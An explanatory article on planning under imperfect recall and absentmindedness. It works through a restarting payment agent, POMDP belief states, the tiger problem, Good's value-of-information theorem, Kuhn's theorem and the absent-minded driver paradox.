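# Multi-step planning by AI agents that are unsure what they have observed

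## What are a plan, an observation and a memory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, human or artificial, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. Often the agent acts, sees something, and then acts again. It can decide at the start what it will do after each thing it might see, or it can decide each step when it gets there. Both methods work equally well for an agent that forgets nothing. The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced this condition, called perfect recall, in 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein observed in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) that game theory had since mostly left out problems that violate it.

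Those problems also arise in software. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out that designers may want a program to delete private data after use, and that one program may act from many machines that do not share what they have seen. An agent has forgotten something if it once had the information but can no longer base its action on it. Neither "know" nor "forget" is meant in a psychological sense here.

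### A payment in three steps

Imagine a software agent that must pay a supplier. It checks which of two bank accounts the supplier now uses, sends the money, and logs the payment in the company's books. The server may restart the agent between any two of these steps, leaving it with only the information that survived the restart. For now, we assume that all of it survives.

Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree that branches wherever something could go more than one way:

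- Chance moves first. With probability 0.6 the supplier uses the new account, with probability 0.4 the old one.
- The check shows the agent which account it is. The agent then hands the job to a human clerk, which ends it, or goes on.
- If it goes on, it sends the money to the old account or to the new one.
- Last, it writes "old" or "new" in the log.

That makes ten endings, five for each account. Every ending has a utility, a number for how good it is. Money in the right account with a true log entry is worth 3. The clerk always pays correctly but slowly, which is worth 2. Money in the wrong account is worth −3, and a false log entry subtracts another 1.

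A history is everything that has happened up to a given point in the tree, for example "the supplier uses the new account, the agent went on, the agent paid the new account". An information set is a group of histories that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to act. The agent knows which set it is in, but not which history in the set actually happened. Our agent has eight decision points (two after the check, two at the sending step and four at the log), and as long as nothing gets lost, each is a separate information set.

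A plan fixes an action, or a chance mix of actions, for every information set, including those the agent will never reach if it keeps to the plan. The literature also says "strategy" or "policy". With two options in each of eight sets there are 256 plans that leave nothing to chance. To find the expected utility of a plan, multiply the utility of each ending by the probability of getting there under the plan, and add up:

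U(plan) = Σ P(ending | plan) × u(ending)

The ex ante optimal plan is the one with the highest total, as judged before the first step. Here, that plan is to go on, pay the account that the check showed, and log it truthfully. Its expected utility is 3.

The tree has no branch for the observation and shows it only through which histories the agent can tell apart, which is a real weakness of the diagram. In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) distinguish the flow of information that reaches an agent from the stock that it retains. An observation belongs to the flow and a memory to the stock, but an information set shows only the stock. If the agent had no choice to make between the check and the sending, the tree would look the same whether the check failed or the agent lost the result. Battigalli and Generoso illustrate the distinction with chess. Two amateurs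 at a kitchen table see every move but must remember the earlier ones, whereas an online platform keeps the whole list of moves on view. The players receive the same information in both cases, but a bad memory does no harm on the platform. The payment log is meant to serve the agent as the list of moves serves the players.

### What a restart can wipe out

An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets an earlier observation or one of its own earlier actions. Piccione and Rubinstein formalize this by defining the agent's experience at each history as the ordered sequence of information sets it has passed through and actions it took there. The agent has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set have the same experience. Bonanno (2004), in *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games*, characterizes perfect recall by two independent kinds of memory, memory of what the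 agent knew and memory of what it did, and a restart can damage either.

A restart between the check and the sending erases the result of the check, and the agent cannot look it up again. At the sending step, "new account, went on" and "old account, went on" now share an information set, so the plan must name one account for both. Going on whatever the check shows and paying the new account has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. Always calling the clerk gives 2. The best plan is to call the clerk if the check shows the old account, and to go on and pay the new account if it shows the new one. This gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, only 0.4 less than if the agent remembered the result. At the sending step the agent has forgotten the result, but it can infer that the account is new, because under this plan it would otherwise have called the clerk.

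Under the same plan, if the check shows the old account, the agent is supposed to call the clerk, which gives 2. But the agent then knows which account is right, and a different plan for the rest of the job, "go on and pay the old account", would give 3. An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later point, it still prefers what its best earlier plan prescribes there, so the plan fails this test. Piccione and Rubinstein call this property "time consistency" and give an example with the same structure.

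How bad this failure is depends on what the agent can commit to when it reviews its plan. The tempting alternative works only if the agent's later self, which will have forgotten the check, cooperates. If that later self keeps to the original plan and pays the new account, going on leads to −3, and calling the clerk was right. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that their test is very strong, and that an agent which expects to revise its plans again would be naive to count on such a commitment. Battigalli (1997) proposed a different criterion, "constrained time consistency". Whether a forgetful agent should count as consistent still depends on which definition one chooses, and some disagreements about forgetful agents are partly disagreements about that choice.

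An agent can also forget its own action. This happens if the agent restarts after sending the payment but before logging it, and this time remembers the result of the check but not which account it paid. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses the term "A-loss recall" for cases like this, where an agent forgets only its own move. The loss is harmless here because the agent meant to pay the account that the check showed, so it logs that account. But if the agent made a mistake in carrying out its plan, or the plan was to choose an account at random, it cannot infer from the plan which account it paid. The inference also requires the agent to know its plan. Piccione and Rubinstein list partial recall of one's own strategy among the things that their framework cannot handle.

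Absentmindedness is a form of memory loss in which the agent can't tell apart two points on the same path, so it may not know whether it has already acted. Suppose the agent knows the right account and only has to choose between sending the money and moving on. After the first payment, with probability q, it restarts before anything reaches the log. It then finds an open invoice and an empty log, just as it did before it paid. Both points are in the same information set, so any plan must treat them alike. If the plan is to send the money, the agent risks paying twice, but if the plan is not to send it, the supplier never gets the money.

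A plan may also leave the choice to chance, with a fresh draw each time the agent faces it. Let p be the probability of sending, let a double payment be worth −3 and no payment 0, and allow at most one restart. Then

U(p) = 3p(1 − q) + q[3p(1 − p) − 3p²] = 3p − 6qp²

If restarts are rare (q of at most 1/4), the best plan is always to send and accept an occasional double payment. For larger q, the best p is 1/(4q). If a restart is certain, the agent should send with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 3/8, compared with 0 for never sending and −3 for always sending. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a plan that uses chance can do better than every plan that doesn't only if the agent is absentminded. The square in the formula explains why. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that absentmindedness makes expected utility depend on a higher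 power of the probabilities at one information set, because the agent applies the same rule more than once before reaching an ending.

Some papers exclude such cases. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) rules out paths that cross an information set twice, a condition it calls the Heraclitus property. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) also excludes absentmindedness but keeps the milder kinds of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein's central example, a driver who cannot tell which motorway exit he has reached, has the same structure as the double payment.

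Better records can reduce the agent's uncertainty about what it has done. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude external memory aids such as logs by assumption, so an agent that can read a complete log faces a different tree, with smaller information sets. But the log may be wrong, because sending a payment and logging it are separate steps and a restart can fall between them. If the agent sends first, the restart leaves a payment with no entry, and if it logs first, the restart leaves an entry for a payment it never made. Engineers often change the service instead, using an idempotency key, which is an identifier that the service will process only once. A second request with the same key does nothing, so an agent that can't remember whether it sent a payment can safely send it again.

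### Unsure of what?

An agent can be unsure about the state of the world, about where it is in the history, or about what its evidence is. These kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in practice.

An agent with a perfect memory can still be uncertain about the world. Suppose its payment request times out. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid and the confirmation was lost. The agent knows exactly what it did and saw, but not whether the supplier has the money. Two studies report errors that can occur without any loss of memory. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested nine recent language models in simulated services with faults like this one. When the account's records could show whether the first request had succeeded, the strongest models, under instructions to act exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request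 was still in transit, so that a look-up found nothing, they duplicated an action in 56%. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs with unstaged failures, in which an agent's code had crashed after some of its changes had already taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of 143 such cases, and 20 of those 30 were duplications. Nearly all the cases came from one shopping application, so the rate may not carry over to others.

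Ordinary planning methods are designed for this kind of uncertainty. Exactly one of the possibilities is true, and the agent can give each a probability. Each new observation adds to the old ones, so the agent can keep a running summary of the probabilities, called its belief state, and plan from that. If the agent forgets the result of the check, it is still unsure about a plain fact, namely which account is right, and Bayes' rule still gives that fact a probability, but the agent's evidence no longer accumulates. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note that most of the standard formalisms for planning under uncertainty in AI assume perfect recall.

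Uncertainty about one's place in the history is harder to treat as ordinary uncertainty about the world. After a certain restart, the absentminded agent might know every fact about how the whole history will go and still not know whether it has already paid. A single history can also contain both the point before the first payment and the point after it. If the agent always sends and always restarts, it reaches each point with probability 1. These probabilities sum to 2, so they cannot serve as its degrees of belief until some further rule scales them down, and more than one rule is available. Uncertainty of this kind also conflicts with Leonard Savage's classical theory, in which a state of the world is a scenario that does not depend on what the agent does. Whether there is ever a point after the first payment depends on whether the agent sends the first time, as Piccione and Rubinstein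 say of their driver's second exit.

The tree cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about what its own evidence is. Suppose an agent can tell, before it pays, that it has not yet paid, but after paying and restarting it cannot tell whether it has paid. No grouping into information sets describes this, because the point after the restart would have to share a set with the point before the payment, which is in a set by itself. If the restarted agent noticed that it was unsure, it could infer that it had paid, since an agent that had not yet paid would be sure. To stay unsure, it has to be unable to tell what its own evidence is. Such evidence is called opaque. A blurred scan of an account number is not opaque in this sense if the agent is certain how the scan looks and unsure only of the number. An agent with opaque evidence cannot simply look up what its plan prescribes, because the plan's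 instructions have the form "if this is your information, do that".

Two sensible principles are in tension in these cases. One is that an agent that has found the best plan need not check it again when it acts, unless its information or preferences have changed in a way it did not foresee. The other is that an agent should always do whatever has the highest expected utility given its beliefs at that moment. Piccione and Rubinstein think that forgetting can make the two principles conflict outright. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but are consistent when analyzed carefully. An agent in the middle of a job needs to know when it can follow its plan without checking it again.

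## When does fresh deliberation always agree with the plan?

An agent can safely follow an earlier plan if deliberating again at the moment of action would give the same answer. In a large class of problems, it always does. The standard model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it observes imperfectly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building. Its wheels sometimes slip, and its sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner.

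### Planning with a belief state

A POMDP consists of

- a set of states, exactly one of which is the actual state of the world at each step;
- a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward, which is the utility that the agent can expect at once from taking a in s;
- a set of observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when a has led to s′.

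The agent knows all these numbers but not which state it is in. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, and may give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. It needs its history, but the history grows with every step. The belief state stays the same size, because it holds only a probability b(s) for each state s. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

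b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old probabilities to calculate how likely each state is after the action. The factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation was more likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row from west to east. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability. Each time it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move without seeing the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is also an observation, and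 the robot can infer from it that it is probably at the eastern end.

Once the agent has computed its belief state correctly, nothing else in its history would tell it more about the present state. It can therefore plan on belief states alone. Let V_t(b) be the expected utility of acting as well as possible with t steps left, starting from belief state b. Then V₀ = 0, and

V_t(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V_{t−1}(b′) ]

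where b′ is the belief state that follows from b, a and o. This is the Bellman equation. The first term is what the action earns now. The second is an average over the things the agent might see next, each with the value of the best continuation. Actions that gather information need no special treatment, because their benefit shows up in the second term.

### The tiger problem

In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent faces two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and at the start the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and otherwise behind the wrong one.

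Opening a door at once has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. One reading raises the probability of the side it points to from 0.5 to 0.85, and opening the other door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two agreeing readings, the probability is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the other door is worth about +6.7. A left reading and a right reading cancel out, so the probabilities depend only on how many more readings one side has than the other.

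| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected utility of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

If the game ends when a door opens, and nothing is discounted, the agent should listen until it has a lead of three. This takes 4.2 readings on average and yields a net reward of 5.2. Waiting for a lead of two takes only 2.7 readings but yields 4.0, and waiting for a lead of four yields 4.2.

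Kaelbling and colleagues arrive at a lead of two because they solve a different game, in which the tiger is placed behind a random door after each opening, play continues, and later rewards are discounted. Listening again therefore also delays every later reward. Even without discounting, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step in the repeated game, while waiting for a lead of three earns only 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues also find that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, and so has to keep track of more.

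### Why the two answers coincide

A shorter version of the game makes the structure visible. Let the agent listen at most twice, and let it leave without opening a door, for 0. The best plan is to listen twice, open the other door if the readings agree, and leave if they don't. The possible pairs of readings are left-left, right-right, left-right and right-left, and in that order they contribute

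U(plan) = 0.3725 × 6.68 + 0.3725 × 6.68 + 0.1275 × 0 + 0.1275 × 0 − 2 ≈ 2.98

Suppose the agent has just heard left twice and, instead of consulting its plan, works out afresh what to do. Opening the right door is worth 6.68, leaving is worth 0, and opening the left door is worth about −97, so it opens the right door, as planned. The calculation no longer includes the 2 it lost by listening, but including it would lower the value of every option equally and so wouldn't change the choice.

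The proof that this always happens is short. Suppose the agent has taken its first action, and let q(o) be the part of its plan that applies if it then observes o.

1. Every ending lies behind exactly one observation. The sum over endings that gives the plan's expected utility therefore splits into one sum for each observation.
2. The probability of an ending behind o is the probability of observing o, times the probability of that ending given o and q(o). Taking out the common factor gives U(plan) = Σₒ P(o) × U(q(o) | o).
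3. A change to q(o) changes only the term for o.
4. Suppose that the agent observes o and finds a continuation that is better than q(o) by some amount δ. A plan containing that continuation would have been better from the start, by P(o) × δ. So if P(o) is above zero, the original plan was not the best one.
5. Conversely, an agent that picks the best continuation after each observation makes every term as large as it can be, and with it the sum. Doing this from the last step backwards, and then choosing the best first action, yields an ex ante optimal plan.

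Working backwards like this is the usual way to solve a decision tree, and the Bellman equation applies the same procedure to belief states. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, identifies the dynamic consistency of expected utility with the law of iterated expectation, E[U] = E[E[U | W]]. By this law, the agent's overall expected utility equals the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation W, weighted by how probable each observation is. Giang points out that without this law, it would be impossible to work backwards or to break a large planning problem into smaller ones.

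Fresh deliberation can differ from an optimal plan in two cases. If two continuations are equally good, it may pick the one that isn't in the plan, which loses nothing. If an observation has probability zero, its term has no weight, so a plan can be ex ante optimal and still prescribe a bad continuation after that observation. An agent that works backwards through the whole tree avoids this second problem, because it picks a good continuation after that observation too.

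### What the proof takes for granted

The utilities of the endings have to be the same when the agent plans and when it acts, which rules out changes of taste. Suppose the agent minds listening more once it has heard the tiger, so that the second reading now lowers its utility by 6 instead of 1. That reading would bring it 4.98 on average, so it now prefers to leave. Battigalli contrasts this source of inconsistency, which the economist Robert Strotz studied in 1956, with forgetting.

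The agreement depends just as much on the agent ranking plans by expected utility. Hurwicz's criterion, a rule for agents that have no probabilities to go on, ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes, and Giang cites it as dynamically inconsistent. Suppose the weights are equal, and the agent gets 0 if some event fails to occur. If the event occurs, the agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a gamble that yields 0 or 1. Beforehand, planning to gamble scores 0.5 (worst 0, best 1) and planning to take the sure thing scores 0.3 (worst 0, best 0.6). Once the event has occurred, the sure thing scores 0.6 and the gamble still scores 0.5, so the agent wants to switch. The ranking changes because the 0 from the other branch lowered the sure thing's score beforehand but no longer counts. Under expected utility, that branch would have added the same amount to both plans and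 so could not have affected their ranking.

The agent can choose each q(o) separately because it has perfect recall. An agent that will forget which observation it made has to compromise between branches, as in the payment example, and the best compromise may not be the best choice in any of them.

The agent needs to remember only the information that bears on what to do next, which is less than perfect recall requires. In the tiger game without a limit on readings, an agent that stores only the current lead does as well as one that stores every reading. It can't tell "nothing heard yet" from "one left, one right", and since both points can lie on one path, this counts as absentmindedness by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition. It does no harm, because the belief state and everything still to come are the same at both points.

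Observations must divide the possibilities into non-overlapping cells. If one history fell under two observations, step 1 would count its endings twice. The agent must also be able to tell which cell it is in, which rules out opaque evidence but not noisy readings like those in the tiger problem.

The agent must also conditionalize, meaning that it sets its new probabilities to its old ones conditional on what it has observed. The weights inside U(q(o) | o) are these conditional probabilities, and fresh deliberation has to use the same ones. An agent that counted every reading twice would be 97% confident after a single reading, and would open a door expecting +6.7 even though it had calculated the value as −6.5 when planning. Conditionalizing makes an agent consistent but not necessarily right, because if listening is less reliable than it assumes, the same error will affect both its plan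 and its later deliberation.

Finally, what the agent would do after one observation must not affect what happens after another. This rules out, for example, a predictor who works out what the agent would do on hearing "left" and uses that to set the reward behind "right". The choice for "left" would then affect both terms, so the best choice within its own branch could be bad for the plan as a whole.

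When all of this holds, the amount of computation required can determine whether the agent plans everything in advance or decides as it goes. *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, describes a household robot that moves cups and other objects around on tables. A full plan, with a branch for everything the robot might perceive, would be far too large to compute. Instead, the robot plans as if its actions had predictable effects on its belief state, so its plan needs no branches, and it plans again whenever it detects a deviation. Its goals are also about beliefs, for example that the cup is in the cupboard with a probability above 0.95. The proof supports planning again from the current belief state, since an exact planner would lose nothing by doing so, but it does not cover this robot, because neither its first plan nor its second is exactly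 optimal.

### Free information

The proof has a well-known consequence. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it chooses, and raises it if there is some chance that the information will change its choice for the better. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines and traces the idea back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Let U(a | o) be the expected utility of act a given observation o. Then

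- choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₒ P(o) U(a | o);
- looking first is worth Σₒ P(o) maxₐ U(a | o).

The second value can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that has looked can still choose the same act whatever it saw. The second value is larger if a different act is better after some observation with positive probability.

An observation that never lowers expected value may also fail to raise it. If the tiger agent can leave for a reward of 0 and listening carries no penalty, a single reading is worth nothing, because the agent still leaves when it is 85% sure where the tiger is. Two readings are worth 4.98. An agent that valued each reading separately would therefore decline the first if listening carried any penalty, even though the pair would be worth taking at a total penalty of 2. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake because the value it assigns to the first reading depends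 on the best continuation, which includes the second.

According to Skyrms, the theorem assumes that looking does not itself reduce the agent's utility or change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on what it sees and then choose the best act. If it expects to draw the wrong conclusion or choose badly, it may do better not to look. Finally, the act must not be evidence about the state. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by its expected utility conditional on taking it, and so can rate an act as bad merely because it is evidence of a bad state.

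London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a similar list and add the technical condition that the agent's initial probabilities must sum to 1, even over infinitely many possibilities. They also note that the standard theorem assumes the agent's values are settled, and prove a counterpart for an agent that can first clarify what it wants.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to cases where the agent cannot name anything it has learned for certain. For example, someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 70% confident that it is green without being able to name any fact that they are now sure of. Skyrms drops nearly all assumptions about the observation itself, but still requires the agent to trust its later probabilities. If the agent supposes that it will later give some claim a probability of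 0.7, it must already give the claim 0.7 under that supposition. This condition fails for an agent that expects to be brainwashed, and it can fail for one that cannot tell what it has learned.

Information also has to come without delay to count as free. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) studies a searcher who checks one sector for a submarine each day and has to say where it is on the last day. An extra day gives the searcher one more look, but the submarine also moves once more before the prediction. If the search starts when the submarine's probability of being in each sector no longer changes from day to day, extra days never hurt. From other starting points they can hurt, and in one of the paper's examples every additional day makes the best possible prediction worse. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem compares two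 ways of making the same decision and the extra day changes the decision. But it means the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that keeps collecting evidence while the world changes.

### Randomizing at the start or on the way

Even an agent with perfect recall may have a reason to randomize if somebody is trying to predict it. Suppose an agent must send both halves of a file to the same server, either A or B, and an eavesdropper should not be able to guess which. The agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between the plans "both to A" and "both to B". Or it can toss a coin when it sends the first half, and then send the second half to the same server. Both methods give the same result.

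By Kuhn's theorem (1953), an agent with perfect recall can replace any initial lottery over whole plans with separate randomization at each information set and keep the same probability for every history. At each information set, the agent considers only the plans in the lottery that could have brought it there, and chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of those plans' total probability. This is well defined because, under perfect recall, all histories in an information set contain the same earlier actions by the agent, so the same plans could have led to each of them.

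The recipe fails if the agent forgets where it sent the first half of the file. A fresh coin toss for the second half splits the file between the servers half the time, and no other pair of probabilities reproduces the original lottery. Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every lottery over plans has a step-by-step equivalent, the agent must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, remark that most textbooks omit the converse.

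Everything above assumes that the agent knows the whole tree from the start. In their own paper, Foo and Schipper drop this assumption and let the agent discover new possibilities as it goes along. A plan cannot contain an instruction for an event that the agent has never conceived of. Perfect recall still lets step-by-step randomizing match any lottery over the plans that the agent can conceive of, as long as the agent does not invent a false past to explain how it got where it is. The converse, that such matching implies perfect recall, fails in general, and they recover it only by requiring that the agent's awareness stay the same along every path.

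An agent with perfect recall can also replace step-by-step randomizing with a single lottery at the start, but an absentminded agent sometimes can't. If the restart in the double-payment example is certain, a lottery between always sending and never sending can't produce exactly one payment, but randomizing afresh each time can.

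## What goes wrong when an agent cannot tell which step it has reached?

The proof that fresh deliberation agrees with the plan first assigns each ending to the one observation that leads to it. This assignment can fail when the agent is absentminded, because it may make the same observation twice on the way to one ending. Piccione and Rubinstein built a very small example in 1997, and most of the later debate is about it.

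### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the motorway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this when he makes his plan.

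Such problems are common outside motorway driving. Levati, Uhl and Zultan mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2013) that two of their mothers take a daily pill for blood pressure and often can't remember whether they have taken that day's. Even someone with a good memory can lose track. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

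Because both exits are in one information set, the driver's plan has to treat them alike. Always leaving gives him 0 and never leaving gives him 1, so no plan without chance ever gets him home. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time. He then leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

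U(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected utility of 4/3. In nine trips, he will on average end up in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times.

### The calculation at an exit

The problem is easiest to see when the driver cannot randomize. He has decided never to leave, and he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past both exits on every trip, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth only 1, so he wants to leave. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one. He must therefore be at the first exit now, where leaving is worth 0, so he should continue. That returns him to his original plan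 and to the same argument for leaving.

Randomizing does not remove the conflict. Over nine trips on the best plan, the driver reaches the first exit nine times and the second exit six times on average, so he makes 9 of his 15 choices at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein let his belief match this long-run frequency, so he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit.

Now let him reconsider p at the exit, on the understanding that the new value will apply both here and at any exit still to come. Write α for his probability that this is the first exit. If it is, the whole problem still lies ahead of him, and p is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If it is the second exit, p is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Taken together, this is

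V(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, or at 0 if that number is negative. For α = 3/5, the answer is 1/3. The driver planned to continue with probability 2/3 and now prefers 1/3. By his own reckoning at the exit, the change raises his expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet if he had set out with p = 1/3 from the start, the trip would have been worth 1, no more than never leaving.

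The first part of the formula is the quantity that the driver already maximized in the bar, and it peaks at p = 2/3. The second part increases as p falls, so any doubt about whether this is the first exit makes him prefer a p below 2/3, which means a higher chance of leaving than he planned. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that he will endorse his plan only if he is certain that he has not yet passed an exit, and they find that belief unreasonable in someone who intends to pass the first exit two times out of three.

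His new choice also invalidates the belief it was based on. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 rarely reaches the second exit, so he should be more confident that he is at the first. This raises his preferred p again. If he has been continuing with probability q, his belief that he is at the first exit is α = 1/(1 + q), and his preferred p is (4 − 3q)/6.

| Probability of continuing (q) | Belief that this is the first exit | Probability he now prefers | Value of q as judged in the bar |
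|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The driver's belief and choice are consistent with each other only at 4/9. This is the only dynamically consistent plan, meaning the only one he would not want to change on reaching an exit. Its expected payoff is about 0.15 per trip lower than the best plan's.

These numbers depend on the rule that turns frequencies into beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule under which a driver following the best plan would believe with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit. He would then prefer to continue with probability 5/12, so they think that the paradox remains. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that it disappears under a suitable rule.

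### Why the change of mind is odd

People often abandon plans for good reasons, such as learning something new or a change in their tastes. Neither reason applies to the driver. He was certain in the bar that he would come to an exit, so arriving at one tells him nothing new, and he values home, the motel and the disastrous area exactly as before.

The oddity can arise even when the best plan involves no chance. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses left or right three times. It can't tell the first choice from the second, and at the third it no longer knows what it chose before. It gets 1 for left, left, left, 3 for left, right, right, and 0 for any other sequence. The agent's best plan, even if it may randomize, is to go left every time. But at either of the first two choices, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each, so going right from there on is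 worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore wants to abandon its original plan, which was certain to yield 1.

The driver's estimate of his prospects also changes, even if he keeps to his plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, reports Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but would refuse it as soon as he reached an exit. The nine trips yield 12 in total, or 4/3 per trip, and all of it comes from the six trips that reach the second exit. If he averages over the 15 occasions at an exit instead, he counts each of those six trips twice and gets 24/15 = 1.6, so he refuses 4/3.

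The same reply restates the conflict for a computer program. Suppose the driver runs a program at every exit to work out the rational p, and it returns 2/3. He may carry out the result, or erase the program and install one that always continues with some other probability, such as 0.1. If he assumes that he accepted the result at any earlier exit, accepting it now is worth 1.6 to him and the replacement is worth 1.70. He would prefer any replacement strictly between 0 and 2/3. But every trip starts at the first exit, so he would install the replacement there, and a trip with p = 0.1 is worth only 0.37. Piccione and Rubinstein note that 4/9 is the only result he would never want to replace in this way, and add that one can easily find a different test that 4/9 fails.

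They think the driver should keep to the best plan, but they see nothing obviously wrong with the reasoning that leads the driver away from it, and they write that they are "still confused" about how to resolve the conflict. Other authors, including Aumann and colleagues, say there is nothing to resolve, and *Remarks on the absentminded driver* calls the danger of dynamic inconsistency only apparent.

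### Forgetting a move of chance

The payment agent that was going to forget which account was correct wanted to change its plan even though it always knew which step it had reached. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the same kind, chance moves left or right with equal probability and the agent sees which. It can stop, or it can go on and try to match the move. If it goes on, it forgets what it saw. The payoffs are

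| Chance moved | Stop | Go on, choose left | Go on, choose right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after left but, after right, to go on and choose right. It is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The reverse plan, to stop after right and go on only after left, is worth 2.5, and always stopping is worth 2. Under the best plan, the agent goes on only after right, so once it has gone on it can again infer what it has forgotten.

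Suppose chance has moved left. Under the plan, the agent stops and gets 2. It would rather continue and choose left, which would give it 3, so it wants to change its plan for both steps.

This resembles the driver's change of mind, but it has a more ordinary cause. The agent has just learned something it did not know when it planned, and it will forget this before it can use it. If it could carry even one instruction across the gap, it would go on every time, match every move, and earn 3.5 on average instead of 3. The agent would therefore gain from carrying out its revised plan, whereas the driver ends up worse off if he follows his at every exit he comes to.

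As in the payment example, that depends on whether the agent's later self follows the revised plan. Battigalli objects that the agent can't tell its later self about the change, since that later self can't observe that anything unusual has happened. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent may be able to pass on an order even when it can't pass on the reason for it. An officer in the field may be able to signal "fire" to the artillery without being able to describe the enemy's position. Similarly, someone who can't memorize a long situation report may remember the conclusion he drew from it. The tree doesn't show which case applies, because it represents only what the agent knows about the history, not whether it remembers deciding to depart from the plan.

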